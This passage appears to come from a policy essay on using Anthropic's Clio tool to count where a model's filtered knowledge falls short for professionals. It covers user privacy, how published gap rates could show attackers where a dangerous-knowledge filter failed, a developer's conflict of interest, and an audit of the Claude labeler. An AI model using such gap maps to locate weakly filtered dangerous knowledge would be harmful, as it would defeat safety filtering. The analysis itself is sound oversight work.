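Users' trust is harder to secure, because people may object to a study of their questions even if nobody reads them. Outside auditors found no way to identify users from the pilot's results, although *CLIOPATRA* argues that this does not rule out leaks. Professionals may also worry about what happens inside the company. When Clio's results show violations of Anthropic's rules, the company routinely passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. A cluster of toxicologists' questions could be passed on because its name sounds dangerous. The developer should therefore explain before the study what it will pass on, and promise not to use the study to investigate individual accounts.

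The most serious worry is that the results could help an attacker. A false answer from the model protects the public if the attacker believes it, but with a published list of the gaps in the model's knowledge, the attacker would know which answers to distrust. The attacker could also see where the model has few gaps, and therefore where the filter has failed to remove dangerous knowledge. Specialists' questions can also reveal which steps of a process experts find difficult.

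Attackers can test a model themselves, which makes secrecy less valuable, but someone without expertise can't easily tell which answers are wrong. A developer therefore should not publish gap rates for narrow subjects, such as one class of toxin. An attacker would learn little from a single rate for all of toxicology, because it doesn't show which answers to trust.

Publishing a range instead of an exact count can still support a decision if the developer chooses the ranges well. In the earlier example of a database worth building if it would meet at least 2,000 needs a month, publishing "above 2,000" would be enough and would reveal less than the exact number. The developer should announce the threshold before counting so that it can't pick one that makes the result look better. An outside auditor could then see the exact count and the detailed list under a confidentiality agreement, and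 report publicly whether the published statement is true.

### When the developer measures its own safeguards

A developer that estimates D is measuring the downside of its own decision. It may want a low count to defend the filter and reassure professional customers, or a high count to justify loosening an expensive safeguard or selling special access. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the true figure is higher than the published one.

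The developer's choices could together change the result by a large factor, without the developer falsifying anything. It chooses the denominator, whether to include business accounts, which model grades the answers, and whether to describe a suppressed count as "too small to report" or "none found". Each choice can be defended on its own.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* announced the study by Sharma and colleagues described earlier. This is good evidence that commercial interest doesn't always prevent companies from publishing unflattering research, but it doesn't show whether other findings stayed private.

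The pilot removed only part of the conflict of interest. Outside teams chose the questions and wrote the conclusions, but Anthropic chose the teams, paid for the runs, operated the tool and decided which results to share. Anthropic's own model, Claude, also did the labeling, so a study of knowledge gaps would use Claude to label whether its own answers had failed. Shao and colleagues note that they couldn't check their labels against the Claude conversations.

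An outside team could test the labeler without reading any user's messages. Toxicologists would write 200 conversations, half of them containing a knowledge gap, and keep them secret until the developer had finalized the labeler's questions and settings. The developer would then run the labeler on them, much as Anthropic runs each study on WildChat first. The 100 conversations with gaps would be enough to estimate the labeler's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points, and the other 100 would give a rough false alarm rate.

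The team should also publish its definitions and its choice of denominator before the run, and its contract should require the developer to release the main totals whatever they are. If the developer removes any conversations or clusters on privacy or safety grounds, an auditor should recalculate the totals with them included and report the difference.
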